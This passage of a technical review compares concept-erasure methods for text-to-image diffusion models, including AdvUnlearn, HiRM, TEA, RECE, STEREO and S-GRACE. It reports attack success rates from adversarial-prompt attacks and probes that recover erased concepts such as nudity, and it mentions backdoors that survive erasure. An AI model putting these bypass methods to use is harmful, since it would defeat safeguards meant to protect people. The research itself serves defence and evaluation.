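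FID doesn't capture the full loss in quality, however. AdvUnlearn also lowered the CLIP score from the original model's 0.311 to 0.290, compared with 0.302 for ESD, so its images look realistic but match their prompts less closely. SalUn, which retrains the denoiser weights most relevant to the concept, had a lower attack success rate of 11.27% and almost the same CLIP score, 0.287. Zhang and colleagues prefer AdvUnlearn to SalUn for its image quality, but on these figures the advantage is in FID, which was worse for SalUn at 33.62.

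### What the retain set and the attack each contribute

The retain term accounts for the recovery in image quality, but increasing its weight, $\gamma$, reduces robustness. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300, but it also increased the attack success rate from 13.18% to 36.63%. Zhang and colleagues chose $\gamma$ = 0.3 as a compromise.

The contents of the retain set also mattered in a comparison of equal-sized sets from two image datasets, ImageNet and COCO, with and without the language model's filtering.

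| Source of class names | Filtered | ASR (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no | 51.41 | 19.09 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | yes | 45.07 | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| COCO | no | 38.03 | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| COCO | yes | 21.13 | 19.34 | 0.290 |

Filtering helps because the retain term preserves the model's original response to every prompt in the set. ImageNet's classes include "bikini", for example, and preserving pictures of bikinis works against erasing nudity. But filtering lowered the success rate by only 6 points for ImageNet, compared with 17 for COCO, and the success rates for the filtered sets still differed by 24 points, so something else about the COCO classes must help. The CLIP scores fall in the same order as the success rates, so part of the gain in robustness comes from giving up utility.

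Zhang and colleagues measure FID on COCO captions, which could favour a retain set built from COCO classes. The ImageNet retain sets scored about as well, so there is no sign of such an advantage.

The contribution of adversarial training is harder to isolate because the comparison has no encoder trained with a retain set but without an attack. Runs that changed only the attack provide indirect evidence. When the learned vector replaced the concept's name or was added to it, instead of being placed before it, the success rates were 36.63% and 45.07%. A one-step attack gave 28.87%. The FID stayed between 19.34 and 19.92 in all these runs. A good inner attack thus seems to preserve robustness that would otherwise be lost as the retain term pulls the encoder back towards its original behaviour. The CLIP score was about 0.01 lower with the prefix than with the two alternative placements.

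### Styles and objects

AdvUnlearn did better on narrower concepts. The table compares it with ESD under UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Erased concept | ASR (%), ESD | ASR (%), AdvUnlearn | FID, ESD | FID, AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 36 | 2 | 18.71 | 16.96 |
| Church | 60 | 6 | 20.95 | 18.06 |
| Parachute | 58 | 14 | 21.40 | 17.78 |
| Tench | 48 | 4 | 18.12 | 17.26 |
| Garbage truck | 26 | 8 | 24.81 | 17.92 |

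The robust model also had a better FID than ESD for every concept, probably because ESD has no retain set. CLIP scores stayed between 0.305 and 0.308, close to the original model's 0.311. ScissorHands, a method that resets and retrains the connections most sensitive to the concept, matched AdvUnlearn's 6% for churches but had an FID of 68.02.

For churches, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against RACE 38% of the time. Its success rates against the ESD models in the two papers were similar, at 68% and 60%, so the gap between RACE and AdvUnlearn is probably real.

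The example images show how editing the encoder changes what a prompt produces. "Garbage truck in a parking lot" produced an empty-looking parking lot, and "parachute in a desert landscape" produced a desert. "Baby tench in a pond" produced a human baby in a pond, because the encoder had dropped the fish and kept the other words.

Erasing a person's identity from a model can also stop it from generating a face. When Farashah and colleagues used AdvUnlearn to erase one celebrity, a detector found a face in only 70.8% of the pictures generated from prompts for that celebrity. With their own encoder-based method, the share was at least 96.8%. A test that only checks whether the celebrity is recognisable would count a picture without a face as a success.

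### How much of the encoder has to change

If visual attributes depend on the first block, as causal tracing suggests, training that block alone should be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training only the first $N$ layers of the encoder. Training one layer gave satisfactory robustness and utility for styles and objects, but training the first few was not enough for nudity. Training more layers lowered the attack success rate for nudity, but also slightly lowered the CLIP score. They point out that the tracing study used ordinary prompts, not adversarial ones.

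Lee and colleagues' explanation is that nudity often emerges from a combination of cues, such as posture and the amount of exposed skin, while the early layers hold only loose parts of objects and styles that later layers combine. When they tried an existing method that edits one matrix in the first block, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 53.52% of nudity prompts. Training the first block to scramble its own output for nudity badly degraded ordinary pictures, lowering the CLIP score from 0.310 to 0.187.

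Their solution, HiRM, separates the weights it changes from the place where it measures the result. It updates only the first block but computes the loss on the output of the last one. In the simpler version, that loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left\lVert h_i-k\,\hat r_i\right\rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the last block's output for token $i$, $\hat r_i$ a random vector of length one and $k$ a constant. Training therefore scatters the finished representation of the concept. A second version replaces the random vectors with meaningful ones. For Van Gogh, the target is the encoder's output for a broader word such as "painting". For nudity, it is the output for a nude prompt minus a "nudity vector", which they compute from pairs of prompts with and without the concept.

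With the second version, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 19.01% of nudity prompts, and the CLIP score was 0.306, down from 0.315. In the same test, the attack succeeded on 74.65% of prompts against the ESD model, close to Zhang and colleagues' figure, so the two tests seem similarly difficult. A change to the first block can therefore be about as robust as AdvUnlearn, given a suitable loss. The layer study shows that early layers weren't enough for nudity under AdvUnlearn's own loss, a narrower finding than its contrast with causal tracing suggests.

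### Encoder erasure without adversarial prompts

HiRM uses neither an inner attack nor a retain set, which raises the question of how much AdvUnlearn's robustness depends on adversarial training. Farashah and colleagues' TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) also uses no adversarial prompts. It trains on 250 pairs, each with a nude prompt and a similar clothed one. TEA trains a small network to distinguish the two kinds of prompt from the encoder's output, and trains the encoder to make them indistinguishable. A further loss term keeps the clothed prompts' embeddings close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds.

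The encoder is trained against a classifier that takes embeddings as input, so training does not search for inputs that restore the concept. This design follows from the bound, whose last term is zero when no classifier can separate the two kinds of prompt. TEA reduces that separation at every layer of the encoder, most strongly in the final layers.

Farashah and colleagues tested nudity erasure on prompts from MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. On average, these attacks succeeded 1.14% of the time against TEA, 1.38% against AdvUnlearn and 32.62% against ESD. TEA had a better CLIP score (times 100) than AdvUnlearn, 30.72 against 29.17, and the original model scored 31.45. They also erased ten celebrities at once and attacked the models with UnlearnDiffAtk, which succeeded on 4% of images for TEA, 6% for AdvUnlearn and 92% for ESD. They used 50 images per model, so the difference between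 TEA and AdvUnlearn in this test is one image.

These results suggest that much of AdvUnlearn's robustness comes from the choice of network and less from the compute-heavy search. Plain ESD's 3.52% on the encoder also suggests this, although the method damaged other pictures. But TEA's own developers ran the tests, and one good result without adversarial prompts doesn't show that AdvUnlearn could drop its inner attack and keep its scores.

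Farashah and colleagues conclude that methods that erase in the text encoder are more robust, but their table has exceptions in both directions. Safe-CLIP, which also fine-tunes the encoder, had an average attack success rate of 55.96%, while SalUn and GLoCE, which work on the denoiser, had rates of 4.03% and 3.10%. GLoCE was less robust on erased celebrities, where the white-box attack UnlearnDiffAtk reached 38%. Training the encoder evidently makes robustness easier to achieve but does not guarantee it.

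### Moving the encoder to other models

AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, so an operator can put the resulting file into any generator with the same encoder design. The hardened encoder is just as easy to remove, like Receler's eraser. Zhang and colleagues share their models on Hugging Face with the tag "unlearned-text-encoder". They took the encoder they had trained to erase nudity from version 1.4 and inserted it, without further training, into version 1.5 and into DreamShaper and Protogen, two customised models that differ more from version 1.4 than version 1.5 does.

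| Model | ASR (%), original encoder | ASR (%), hardened encoder | FID, original encoder | FID, hardened encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100 | 21.13 | 16.70 | 19.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74 | 16.20 | 16.86 | 19.27 |
| Protogen | 83.10 | 42.96 | 20.63 | 24.47 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14 | 61.27 | 23.01 | 27.40 |

The encoder worked as well on version 1.5 as on the model it was trained with. It removed about half of the successes on Protogen and about a third on DreamShaper, and the FID rose more on these two models.

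The likely reason is that AdvUnlearn's loss depends on one denoiser's predictions. Training stops changing an embedding once version 1.4's denoiser no longer generates nudity from it, but DreamShaper's denoiser may respond differently to the same embedding. No denoiser could recover the concept if the encoder had removed every trace of it, so the weaker transfer suggests that the hardened encoder still passes on some information about nudity that version 1.4 doesn't use. DreamShaper may also generate nude figures more readily from prompts that barely suggest nudity, which would raise its success rate regardless of the encoder. In either case, an operator would have to test the encoder again on each new model.

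The argument that the text encoder is a single entry point is weaker for newer generators, which use more than one encoder. FLUX.1-dev, for instance, takes a summary vector from CLIP and a sequence of token vectors from a second encoder, T5. Lee and colleagues replaced only its CLIP encoder with one edited by HiRM. The success rate of short Ring-A-Bell prompts fell considerably, from 88.42% to 37.89%, even though T5 could still pass on the whole prompt. The older one-matrix edit lowered the rate only to 57.89%, and they conclude that not every method that edits CLIP transfers strongly.

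Farashah and colleagues trained TEA on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it lowered the average success rate from 42.79% to 7.49%, and then loaded both the CLIP and T5 encoders into FLUX.1-dev. The rate on FLUX.1-dev fell from 66.24% to 24.51%, again a smaller reduction than on the original model. Many of the remaining successes were false alarms, in which NudeNet had flagged bare shoulders or midriffs on clothed people. When they judged the Ring-A-Bell pictures with LlavaGuard, a model trained to assess image safety, the rate was 16.46%, compared with 48.10% using NudeNet.

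An operator can edit both the text encoder and the denoiser. Lee and colleagues combined their edited CLIP encoder with denoisers that other methods had edited on FLUX.1-dev. With ESD, short Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded 41.05% of the time on the edited denoiser alone and 12.63% with the encoder added. With EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX, the rate fell from 29.47% to 3.16%. The CLIP score changed by at most 0.001 in both cases. Adding the encoder to a denoiser edited with Ablating raised the success rate of MMA-Diffusion's prompts from 3.20% to 4.40%, but most of the results improved, which suggests that the encoder and denoiser edits block partly different prompts.

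## The case that the concept remains in the weights

AdvUnlearn and Receler leave the denoiser's weights unchanged, so it can still draw the erased concept. RECE edits the denoiser, but someone who can choose the conditioning embedding can cancel the edit exactly. The design of these three methods therefore leaves the concept in the weights. Sceptics suspect that RACE and STEREO, which retrain the denoiser, also only block the inputs that lead to a concept, leaving the denoiser able to draw it, but only experiments can settle this.

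When an edited model fails to generate an erased concept on request, that doesn't show the concept is gone from its weights. After an edit that erases dogs, a model prompted for a dog typically generates a coherent picture of something else. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that an intact model also generates a coherent picture when the prompt is a random string of letters. The edited model may therefore have lost the ability to generate dogs, or it may only have stopped responding to the word.

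### Suppression and removal

Lu and colleagues call the two possibilities "guidance-based avoidance", where the edit interferes with how a prompt steers the picture, and "destruction-based removal", where the edit makes pictures of the concept unlikely even without a prompt. The rest of this report uses the shorter terms "suppression" and "removal".

Bayes' rule makes the difference clearer. The probability that a model produces picture $x$ from prompt $c$ is

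$$p(x\,|\,c)\propto p(x)\,p(c\,|\,x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of the picture without a prompt and $p(c|x)$ measures how well the picture fits the prompt. Suppression changes the second factor, so that pictures of churches no longer count as a good fit for "church". Removal lowers the first factor for every picture with a church in it. Either change stops the prompt from producing churches.

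The two accounts make different predictions once something other than the prompt points to the concept. Suppose the model receives part of a picture, $y$, and has to complete it. Then

$$p(x\,|\,y)\propto p(x)\,p(y\,|\,x)$$

and the factor that suppression changed is gone. A model with churches suppressed should finish a half-drawn church, while a model that has lost them should struggle.

The two explanations also predict different substitutes for the missing concept. If the prompt still steers normally but churches have become unlikely, the model should consistently draw the nearest thing it can. If the steering is broken, the results should vary, much as they do without a prompt. Removal should also damage related concepts more than broken steering does.

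The training losses give some reason to expect that the concept is suppressed rather than removed. ESD's loss constrains the model's prediction for the concept's name, and STEREO's constrains its predictions for the prompts on its list. Neither loss requires the model's unprompted predictions to change, so removal could only be a side effect of changing weights that prompted and unprompted predictions share.

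### Tests that don't search for a prompt

Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten objects and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Only STEREO and RECE were adversarially trained. The others were UCE, the two versions of ESD, gradient ascent and task vectors. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at denoising pictures of the concept. The task-vector method first trains a copy to draw the concept better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

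They searched for inputs, as earlier attacks had done, but also ran several tests, which they call probes, that keep the ordinary prompt and change something else. In one, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finished the picture. In another, they added extra random noise during generation so that the model explored a wider range of pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept.

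| Model | Ordinary generation | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 78.0 | 78.0 | – |
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

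All seven methods appear successful in ordinary generation. But with a head start of five steps, models edited with UCE, either version of ESD, or RECE produce the concept in 32.5% to 42.7% of images, even though the prompt still names the concept they were trained to avoid. This result fits well with the methods suppressing the concept rather than removing it from the weights.

The head start makes these rates harder to interpret, because the original model may already have fixed the broad layout of a church before the erased model takes over. But after the same ten steps, the concept was recognisable in 62.1% of UCE's pictures and only 3.2% of gradient ascent's, so much still depends on the erased model. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

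Damage to the model can also look like removal of the concept. Gradient ascent and STEREO reduced the model's ability to draw unrelated concepts the most, and a model that draws everything less reliably will also finish fewer pictures of churches.

### How much the noise adds

The noise probe gives the model no picture to copy, so whatever appears must come from the prompt and the weights. In one example, it brought back a church after embedding inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had both failed. However, the averages for gradient ascent and STEREO are low, so the probe rarely recovers concepts erased with those methods.

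Part of the effect may come from repeated attempts. Lu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt with different noise settings and kept the one that CLIP matched best to the concept. A model that draws the concept in 1% of ordinary attempts, as ESD-u did, would draw it at least once in about 21% of sets of 24 independent attempts. ESD-u's 27.7% isn't far above that. Komaei Koma and colleagues also recovered erased concepts by changing only the starting noise. Success through repeated attempts still counts against an erasure method, but it is weaker evidence of a hidden ability that only extra noise can reach.

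The results also depend on the sampler. With a standard sampler that adds some randomness at every step, the classifier recognised the concept in 13.0% of pictures for ESD-u, 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x. An operator should therefore test an erased model with the sampler it will use.

Lu and colleagues support the noise probe with a mathematical argument that treats generation as a path through the space of latent images. Randomness can take the path into regions that the edited model would otherwise avoid, and if the model's predictions there still carry a trace of the concept, the chance that the concept returns is above zero. But the argument assumes that such a trace exists and doesn't show that any particular model has one. The chance of the concept returning may also be tiny.

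### Filling gaps and following a classifier

Lu and colleagues also masked the centre of pictures that showed the concept and had the erased models fill the gap. The classifier then recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the pictures, depending on the erasure method, compared with 77.7% for the original model. These figures are weak evidence that the concept remains. The mask covered about a fifth of each picture and the classifier was given the whole picture, so the untouched part could often have been enough for it to recognise the concept.

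The CLIP score inside the masked area is a better guide. Multiplied by 100, it was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 26.3 for RECE and 22.7 for STEREO. STEREO generated much less of the concept in the masked area, while RECE was close to UCE. The task-vector models resisted embedding inversion well, but they scored 25.9 and filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The scores don't clearly separate the methods, however. ESD-u, which looks like suppression in the other probes, scored 23.9, slightly below gradient ascent's 24.8.

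The published version of the study adds a probe that steers generation towards the concept using a small classifier trained to detect it in noisy latents. Lu and colleagues report that this revealed traces of concepts even in models that had resisted other probes. This result is harder to interpret than the noise results because the classifier has learned what the concept looks like and may supply some of what appears.

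To study substitutes for an erased concept, Lu and colleagues generated pictures from models at increasing strengths of erasure and measured how far CLIP's representation of the pictures had moved. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance grew steadily and the pictures often converged on one alternative. With ESD, the distance levelled off and the pictures varied more. These patterns match the predictions for removal and suppression respectively, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a suppressed concept can also have a consistent substitute. They compared four methods, which didn't include STEREO or RECE.

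### What adversarial training changed

Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept without eliminating it. Among the adversarially trained methods, the evidence for this is strongest for RECE. Its extra rounds lowered the rate at which the concept reappeared under added noise from UCE's 21.9% to 13.0%, and the rate after a ten-step head start from 62.1% to 45.4%. But a model that still finishes nearly half the pictures after a head start has evidently kept much of its ability to draw the concept. RECE also did well against UnlearnDiffAtk in this study, so a method can resist a prompt attack and still do poorly on these tests.

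STEREO is harder to classify. It produced the concept least often under added noise, and about a tenth as often as ESD-u after a five-step head start. With a ten-step head start the gap was narrower, at 21.2% for STEREO and 36.9% for ESD-u. One explanation is that STEREO makes it very hard for the model to begin a picture of the concept but leaves part of its ability to finish one. General damage probably doesn't explain why STEREO's rate was 21.2% and gradient ascent's was 3.2%, since the two methods harmed unrelated concepts about equally.

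Lu and colleagues didn't test Receler, RACE or AdvUnlearn. RACE trains the denoiser only at embeddings close to the concept's name, so there is little reason to expect it to remove the concept from the weights, though this is a guess based on its design.

Other work also supports the sceptics. *Erased but Not Forgotten* found that backdoors planted in a model before erasure can survive it, in tests that included RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick et al., 2025) found that an erased model can still generate the concept from the right starting latent. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) objects that most studies focus on prompts and leave the weights largely unexamined. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang et al., 2026) found that further training brought back erased concepts for all six erasure methods tested, though these did not include Receler,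 RACE, STEREO, RECE or AdvUnlearn.

### What a hosted service needs

Defenders of these methods can reply that a hosted service only needs to block the use of a concept, not remove the knowledge behind it. Its users can't give the model a partly denoised latent, add noise between steps or train the weights, so suppression is enough if they are unlikely to find a prompt that produces the concept. Suppression may even be preferable, because removal tends to damage related concepts more.

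The relearning result is a weak objection to this reply because Tae and colleagues assume that the attacker has both the erased model's weights and the original, unerased model. An attacker with the original could use it instead. The result is therefore better evidence of how easily an edit can be reversed than of the risk to a hosted service.

However, accepting this reply means giving up much of the original reason for editing weights. Lu and colleagues recount that researchers turned to weight edits because safeguards applied during generation fail once users have enough access to the model's parameters. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that erasure would hold even then. On a hosted service, the operator can also filter prompts and generated images, so erasure is worthwhile only if it adds protection beyond those filters. And if the operator later publishes the weights, or someone steals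 them, suppression offers far less protection than removal would.

The reply also depends on which features the service offers. If users can upload a picture and have the model fill in or redraw part of it, they can supply visual context much as Lu and colleagues did. Good results on text prompts would not show that the erasure holds up in that case.

### Observations that would tell them apart

Removal is defined by the probability of the concept without a prompt, which none of the probes measures directly. Estimating it by counting unprompted pictures would be impractical for a rare concept such as a tench. A better measure is the denoiser's error on real pictures of the concept, with no prompt given. This kind of error gives a bound on a picture's probability, which RACE's attack relies on. If an edit raised the error on churches but not on other buildings, that would be good evidence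 of removal. An unchanged error on churches would suggest suppression, and a rise on all pictures would suggest general damage.

Repeating the completion probe with an empty prompt would also help show whether a model has lost the concept or only suppresses it. In a suppressed model, the concept's name steers the image away from the concept, so omitting the name should make recovery easier. Omitting it should make little difference if the model has lost the concept.

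A third comparison needs a model that never learned the concept. Gal and colleagues used embedding inversion to make an ordinary model draw toys it had not been trained on, so recovering an erased concept this way doesn't prove that the model retained it. The same doubt applies to any probe that supplies pictures, a trained classifier or further training. If an erased model recovered churches much more readily than a model trained without them, that would be evidence of retained knowledge. Lu and colleagues compare erased models only with the original, so they lack a baseline for a model that never learned the concept. Training one at the scale of Stable Diffusion would be expensive, though a smaller model might be enough.

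Even with that comparison, researchers would have to decide what counts as the concept. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase related styles such as Edvard Munch's. If the model can still imitate Munch, it keeps some of what it needs to imitate Van Gogh. Objects raise a similar problem, because a model that can draw towers, arched windows and crosses can draw most of the parts of a church.

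## How the attack used in training should be designed

Adversarial training can only protect against inputs like those its inner attack finds, and the five methods search for such inputs in very different ways. The last column of the table gives the times Yin and colleagues report, in minutes, for the search alone and for the whole erasure.

| Method | What the search alters | Limit on size | What the search aims for | Steps per search | Example images | Search / total time |
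|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 16 vectors added to the concept's embedding | None | The original model's noise prediction for the concept | 50 | None | 60 / 90 |
| RACE | Conditioning embedding of the concept's name | 0.1 per number | The noise in a picture of the concept | 10 | One generated latent at a time | 30 / 72 |
| STEREO | One new token embedding | None | The noise in pictures of the concept | 3,000 | A gallery from the original model | 33 / 40 |
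| RECE | One conditioning vector | Penalty on length | The original keys and values | None (formula) | None | total under 1 |
| AdvUnlearn | One token embedding before the name | None | The original model's noise prediction for the concept | 30 | None | 950 / 1,170 |

A few long searches can take less compute than many short ones. STEREO has by far the longest search but is one of the less compute-intensive methods, because it searches only twice, for 6,000 steps in total. AdvUnlearn takes 30,000 steps because it starts a new search in each of its 1,000 iterations. Yin and colleagues write that STEREO's resistance to embedding inversion requires significant computation, but in their own timings it takes about as long as plain ESD, which has no inner attack.

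### Thirty steps or one

Of the five, only AdvUnlearn directly compares a one-step attack with a much longer one. Zhang and colleagues trained one text encoder against the usual 30-step search and another against the one-step FGSM. UnlearnDiffAtk then succeeded on 21.13% of nudity prompts against the encoder trained with 30 steps and 28.87% against the one trained with FGSM. Each training iteration took 78.57 seconds with 30 steps and 12.13 seconds with one, so 1,000 iterations take about 22 hours with 30 steps and 3.4 hours with one.

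The two percentages match 30 and 41 successes on the 142 nudity prompts from *To Generate or Not?* (2023), which introduced UnlearnDiffAtk. The difference of 11 prompts, or 7.7 percentage points, is about one and a half standard errors. The longer search probably helps, but this difference could be due to chance, and each percentage comes from a single training run.

These timings suggest that a ten-step search would take very roughly 33 seconds per iteration, less than half the time of the 30-step version. Going from one step to 30 adds 66.4 seconds, or about 2.3 seconds per extra step, and everything else takes almost 10 seconds per iteration. A ten-step search might keep most of the benefit, but Zhang and colleagues give no success rate for one.

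Even a 30-step search is short compared with the attacks used for testing. UnlearnDiffAtk took an average of 26 minutes per prompt, while AdvUnlearn's inner attack takes a little over a minute on the same model of graphics card. Running 1,000 searches as long as UnlearnDiffAtk's would take 18 days.

### Placement and objective

The position of the learned vector mattered more than the number of steps. Compared with putting the vector in front of the concept's name, replacing the name with the vector let UnlearnDiffAtk succeed on 22 more prompts, and adding the vector to the name's token embeddings let it succeed on 34 more. These gaps are about three and four standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

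This may be because UnlearnDiffAtk also puts its adversarial tokens in front of the prompt, although it uses a different loss. Training with a prefix may make the model more robust in general, or only against UnlearnDiffAtk. Testing the model with an attack that inserts its tokens elsewhere would help show which.

The attack's objective determines which models and data the search requires. Receler and AdvUnlearn match the original model's predictions, so they need a frozen copy of the original denoiser. RACE and STEREO need pictures of the concept but no second denoiser.

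The test attacks P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk differ in the same way, and *To Generate or Not?* compares them on an ESD model with nudity erased. UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses target images, succeeded on 108 of 142 prompts, while P4D, which matches a second denoiser's predictions, succeeded on 99. UnlearnDiffAtk also took about a quarter less time. It still succeeded on 105 prompts when the target images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of 1.4, so their source made little difference. This suggests that an inner attack can drop the second denoiser without becoming weaker, although both attacks were run on a finished model, not during training.

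A strict bound on how far the attack can change an input, like RACE's, protects other images but leaves out more distant inputs. An unbounded search can reach those inputs, but it can also drift to embeddings that have little to do with the concept, and training on them may damage other images.

### Searching with the concept's meaning as a guide

Yin and colleagues think this drift is the main weakness of existing inner attacks. They argue that the adversarial samples fit the concept poorly, so using few samples leaves parts of it uncovered and using many harms other concepts. Their October 2025 method, S-GRACE (Semantics-Guided Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure), uses the meaning of the concept's name to keep the search from drifting.

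To measure the fit, they wrote 200 prompts for each concept that make the original model draw it, and averaged the text encoder's output for each prompt. They did the same for each method's adversarial samples and calculated the distance between the centres of the two groups. The table compares these distances with UnlearnDiffAtk's success rates, in percent. It includes CPE (Concept Pinpoint Eraser), another adversarially trained method.

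| Method | Nudity, distance | Nudity, ASR | Church, distance | Church, ASR | Illegal activity, distance | Illegal activity, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 188 | 47.0 | 205 | 38 | 210 | 80.0 |
| Receler | 188 | 42.3 | 205 | 6 | 209 | 95.9 |
| CPE | 138 | 30.3 | 188 | 24 | 135 | 99.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 108 | 21.1 | 166 | 6 | 103 | 78.6 |
| S-GRACE | 23 | 12.7 | 49 | 4 | 18 | 73.5 |

Yin and colleagues emphasise that, for nudity, the attack's success rate falls as the samples get closer to the concept. The results for the other concepts don't support this pattern nearly as well. For churches, the samples from RACE and Receler are equally close to the concept, but the attack succeeded on 19 of 50 prompts against RACE and three against Receler. For illegal activity, S-GRACE's samples were closer to the concept than in any other case, yet the attack still succeeded almost three quarters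 of the time.

The distance is also a poor measure of coverage because it compares only the centres of the two groups. If all 32 of S-GRACE's samples were at the centre of the 200 prompts, the distance would be zero even though the samples covered almost none of the concept's variety. The methods also differ in other ways, including which part of the model they train.

### How S-GRACE works

S-GRACE begins with a list of keywords related to the concept, written by a language model (50 for nudity and objects, ten for artists' styles). It joins a random selection of them to form a starting prompt, then adjusts that prompt's token embeddings $c'$ to lower

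$$\left\lVert n-\epsilon(z_t,t,T_\theta(c'))\right\rVert_2^2+\left\lVert T_\theta(c')-T_{\theta^*}(p)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $n$ is the noise in a latent of the concept, $\epsilon$ is the denoiser, $p$ is the concept's name, and $T_\theta$ and $T_{\theta^*}$ are the edited and original text encoders. The first term is RACE's single-sample objective. The second term, the semantic guidance, pulls the edited encoder's output for the adversarial prompt towards the original encoder's output for the concept's name, so that a noisy gradient from a single sample is less likely to misdirect the search.

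The guidance pulls every sample towards the same point, so any variety must come from the keywords. It also helps less when the search can use more noise samples. In tests on partly erased models, Yin and colleagues found that adding guidance to a search with several samples brought the results closer to the concept in meaning but made their distribution fit the concept worse.

The encoder then trains on the adversarial prompts with the loss

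$$\left\lVert T_\theta(c')-T_{\theta^*}(c')\right\rVert_2^2-\alpha\left\lVert T_\theta(c')-T_{\theta^*}(p)\right\rVert_2^2+\beta\left\lVert T_\theta(r)-T_{\theta^*}(r)\right\rVert_2^2$$

The first term holds the adversarial prompt near its original embedding, the second pushes it away from the concept's name, and the third preserves unrelated keywords $r$. For $\alpha$ below 1, the first two terms together have their minimum at

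$$T_{\theta^*}(c')+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(T_{\theta^*}(c')-T_{\theta^*}(p)\right)$$

For nudity, $\alpha$ is 5/6, so the loss moves a prompt's embedding directly away from the name's, to a target whose distance from the prompt's original embedding is five times the original distance between the two. If the original encoder gave a prompt the same embedding as the name, that embedding would not move, so the loss works only if the adversarial prompts' embeddings differ somewhat from the name's. For churches, $\alpha$ is 1 and the first two terms have no minimum, so only the third term and the short training run limit how far the embedding moves.

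Training is fast because the denoiser is used in the search but not in this loss. S-GRACE runs for 200 steps and learns eight adversarial prompts in each of four rounds, with ten search steps per round. The whole erasure takes four minutes, including 1.2 minutes for the search.

### What S-GRACE achieved

On nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 18 of 142 prompts against S-GRACE and 30 against AdvUnlearn, a gap of a little under two standard errors. The two methods preserved ordinary images about equally well. S-GRACE had an FID of 15.01 and a CLIP score (times 100) of 29.44, while AdvUnlearn had 15.04 and 29.30. P4D succeeded on 14.79% of prompts against S-GRACE and 19.72% against AdvUnlearn. Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 5.63% against S-GRACE, more than against Receler (1.10%) or CPE (zero).

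For objects, S-GRACE was more robust than AdvUnlearn but produced slightly worse images. When parachutes were erased, UnlearnDiffAtk never succeeded in 50 attempts against S-GRACE but succeeded seven times against AdvUnlearn. S-GRACE's FID was 15.79, compared with 14.85 for AdvUnlearn. For churches, the robustness gap was only one prompt, and the FID gap was similar to that for parachutes.

UnlearnDiffAtk is only a partly held-out attack for S-GRACE, because both search for an input that lowers the error in predicting the noise in a picture of the concept. Yin and colleagues also derive their objective with the same argument from Bayes' rule. The searches differ in that UnlearnDiffAtk attacks text and must turn its result into real tokens, while S-GRACE's search can use any values.

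S-GRACE's encoder also transferred to customised models better than AdvUnlearn's. Inserted without further training, it lowered the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk to 43.97% in DreamShaper and 23.24% in Protogen, compared with 61.27% and 42.96% for AdvUnlearn's encoder. This fits the idea that AdvUnlearn transfers weakly because its loss depends on one denoiser's predictions. But on Stable Diffusion 1.5, S-GRACE did slightly worse than AdvUnlearn, at 22.70% against 16.20%.

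### What the ablations support

If S-GRACE succeeds because its samples cover the concept, starting from keywords should matter a great deal, but keywords seem to be essential for some concepts and almost irrelevant for others. Starting from random values instead raised the success rate from 2% to 66% for Van Gogh and from 4% to 14% for churches. For nudity, it raised the number of successful prompts only from 18 to 20.

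Removing the guided optimisation was far more damaging, raising the attack success rate to 73.94% for nudity, 94% for churches and 100% for Van Gogh, close to the rates with no defence. This shows that S-GRACE needs its search, but not that the search has to be guided. A clearer test would keep the keywords and the noise term and remove only the guidance term.

There is some evidence that training on more adversarial samples isn't always better. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 64 nudity prompts against the model trained on 16 samples, 18 against the model trained on 32, and 17 against the model trained on 64, while the FID rose from 13.10 to 15.01 and then 15.96. But the 16-sample model's CLIP score was 31.26, almost the same as the original model's 31.34, so training may have changed it too little overall. Its weakness against the attack is therefore not necessarily due to poor coverage.

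The terms that preserve embeddings are essential for keeping the model usable. Without them, no attacks succeeded, but the nudity model's CLIP score fell below 17 and its FID rose to around 90, so it had lost most of its ability to follow prompts.

### Defeating only the training attack

Training against a weak inner attack may also make that attack fail without removing the inputs it was meant to find, a problem known from image classifiers. Suppose an attacker can set one number anywhere between −1 and 1, and the concept returns only near 0.8. If training makes the loss around the starting point slope towards −1, a one-step attack moves the wrong way and fails. The model looks robust, but a longer search, or one with a different start, still finds 0.8. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which Zhang and colleagues cite, addresses this problem.

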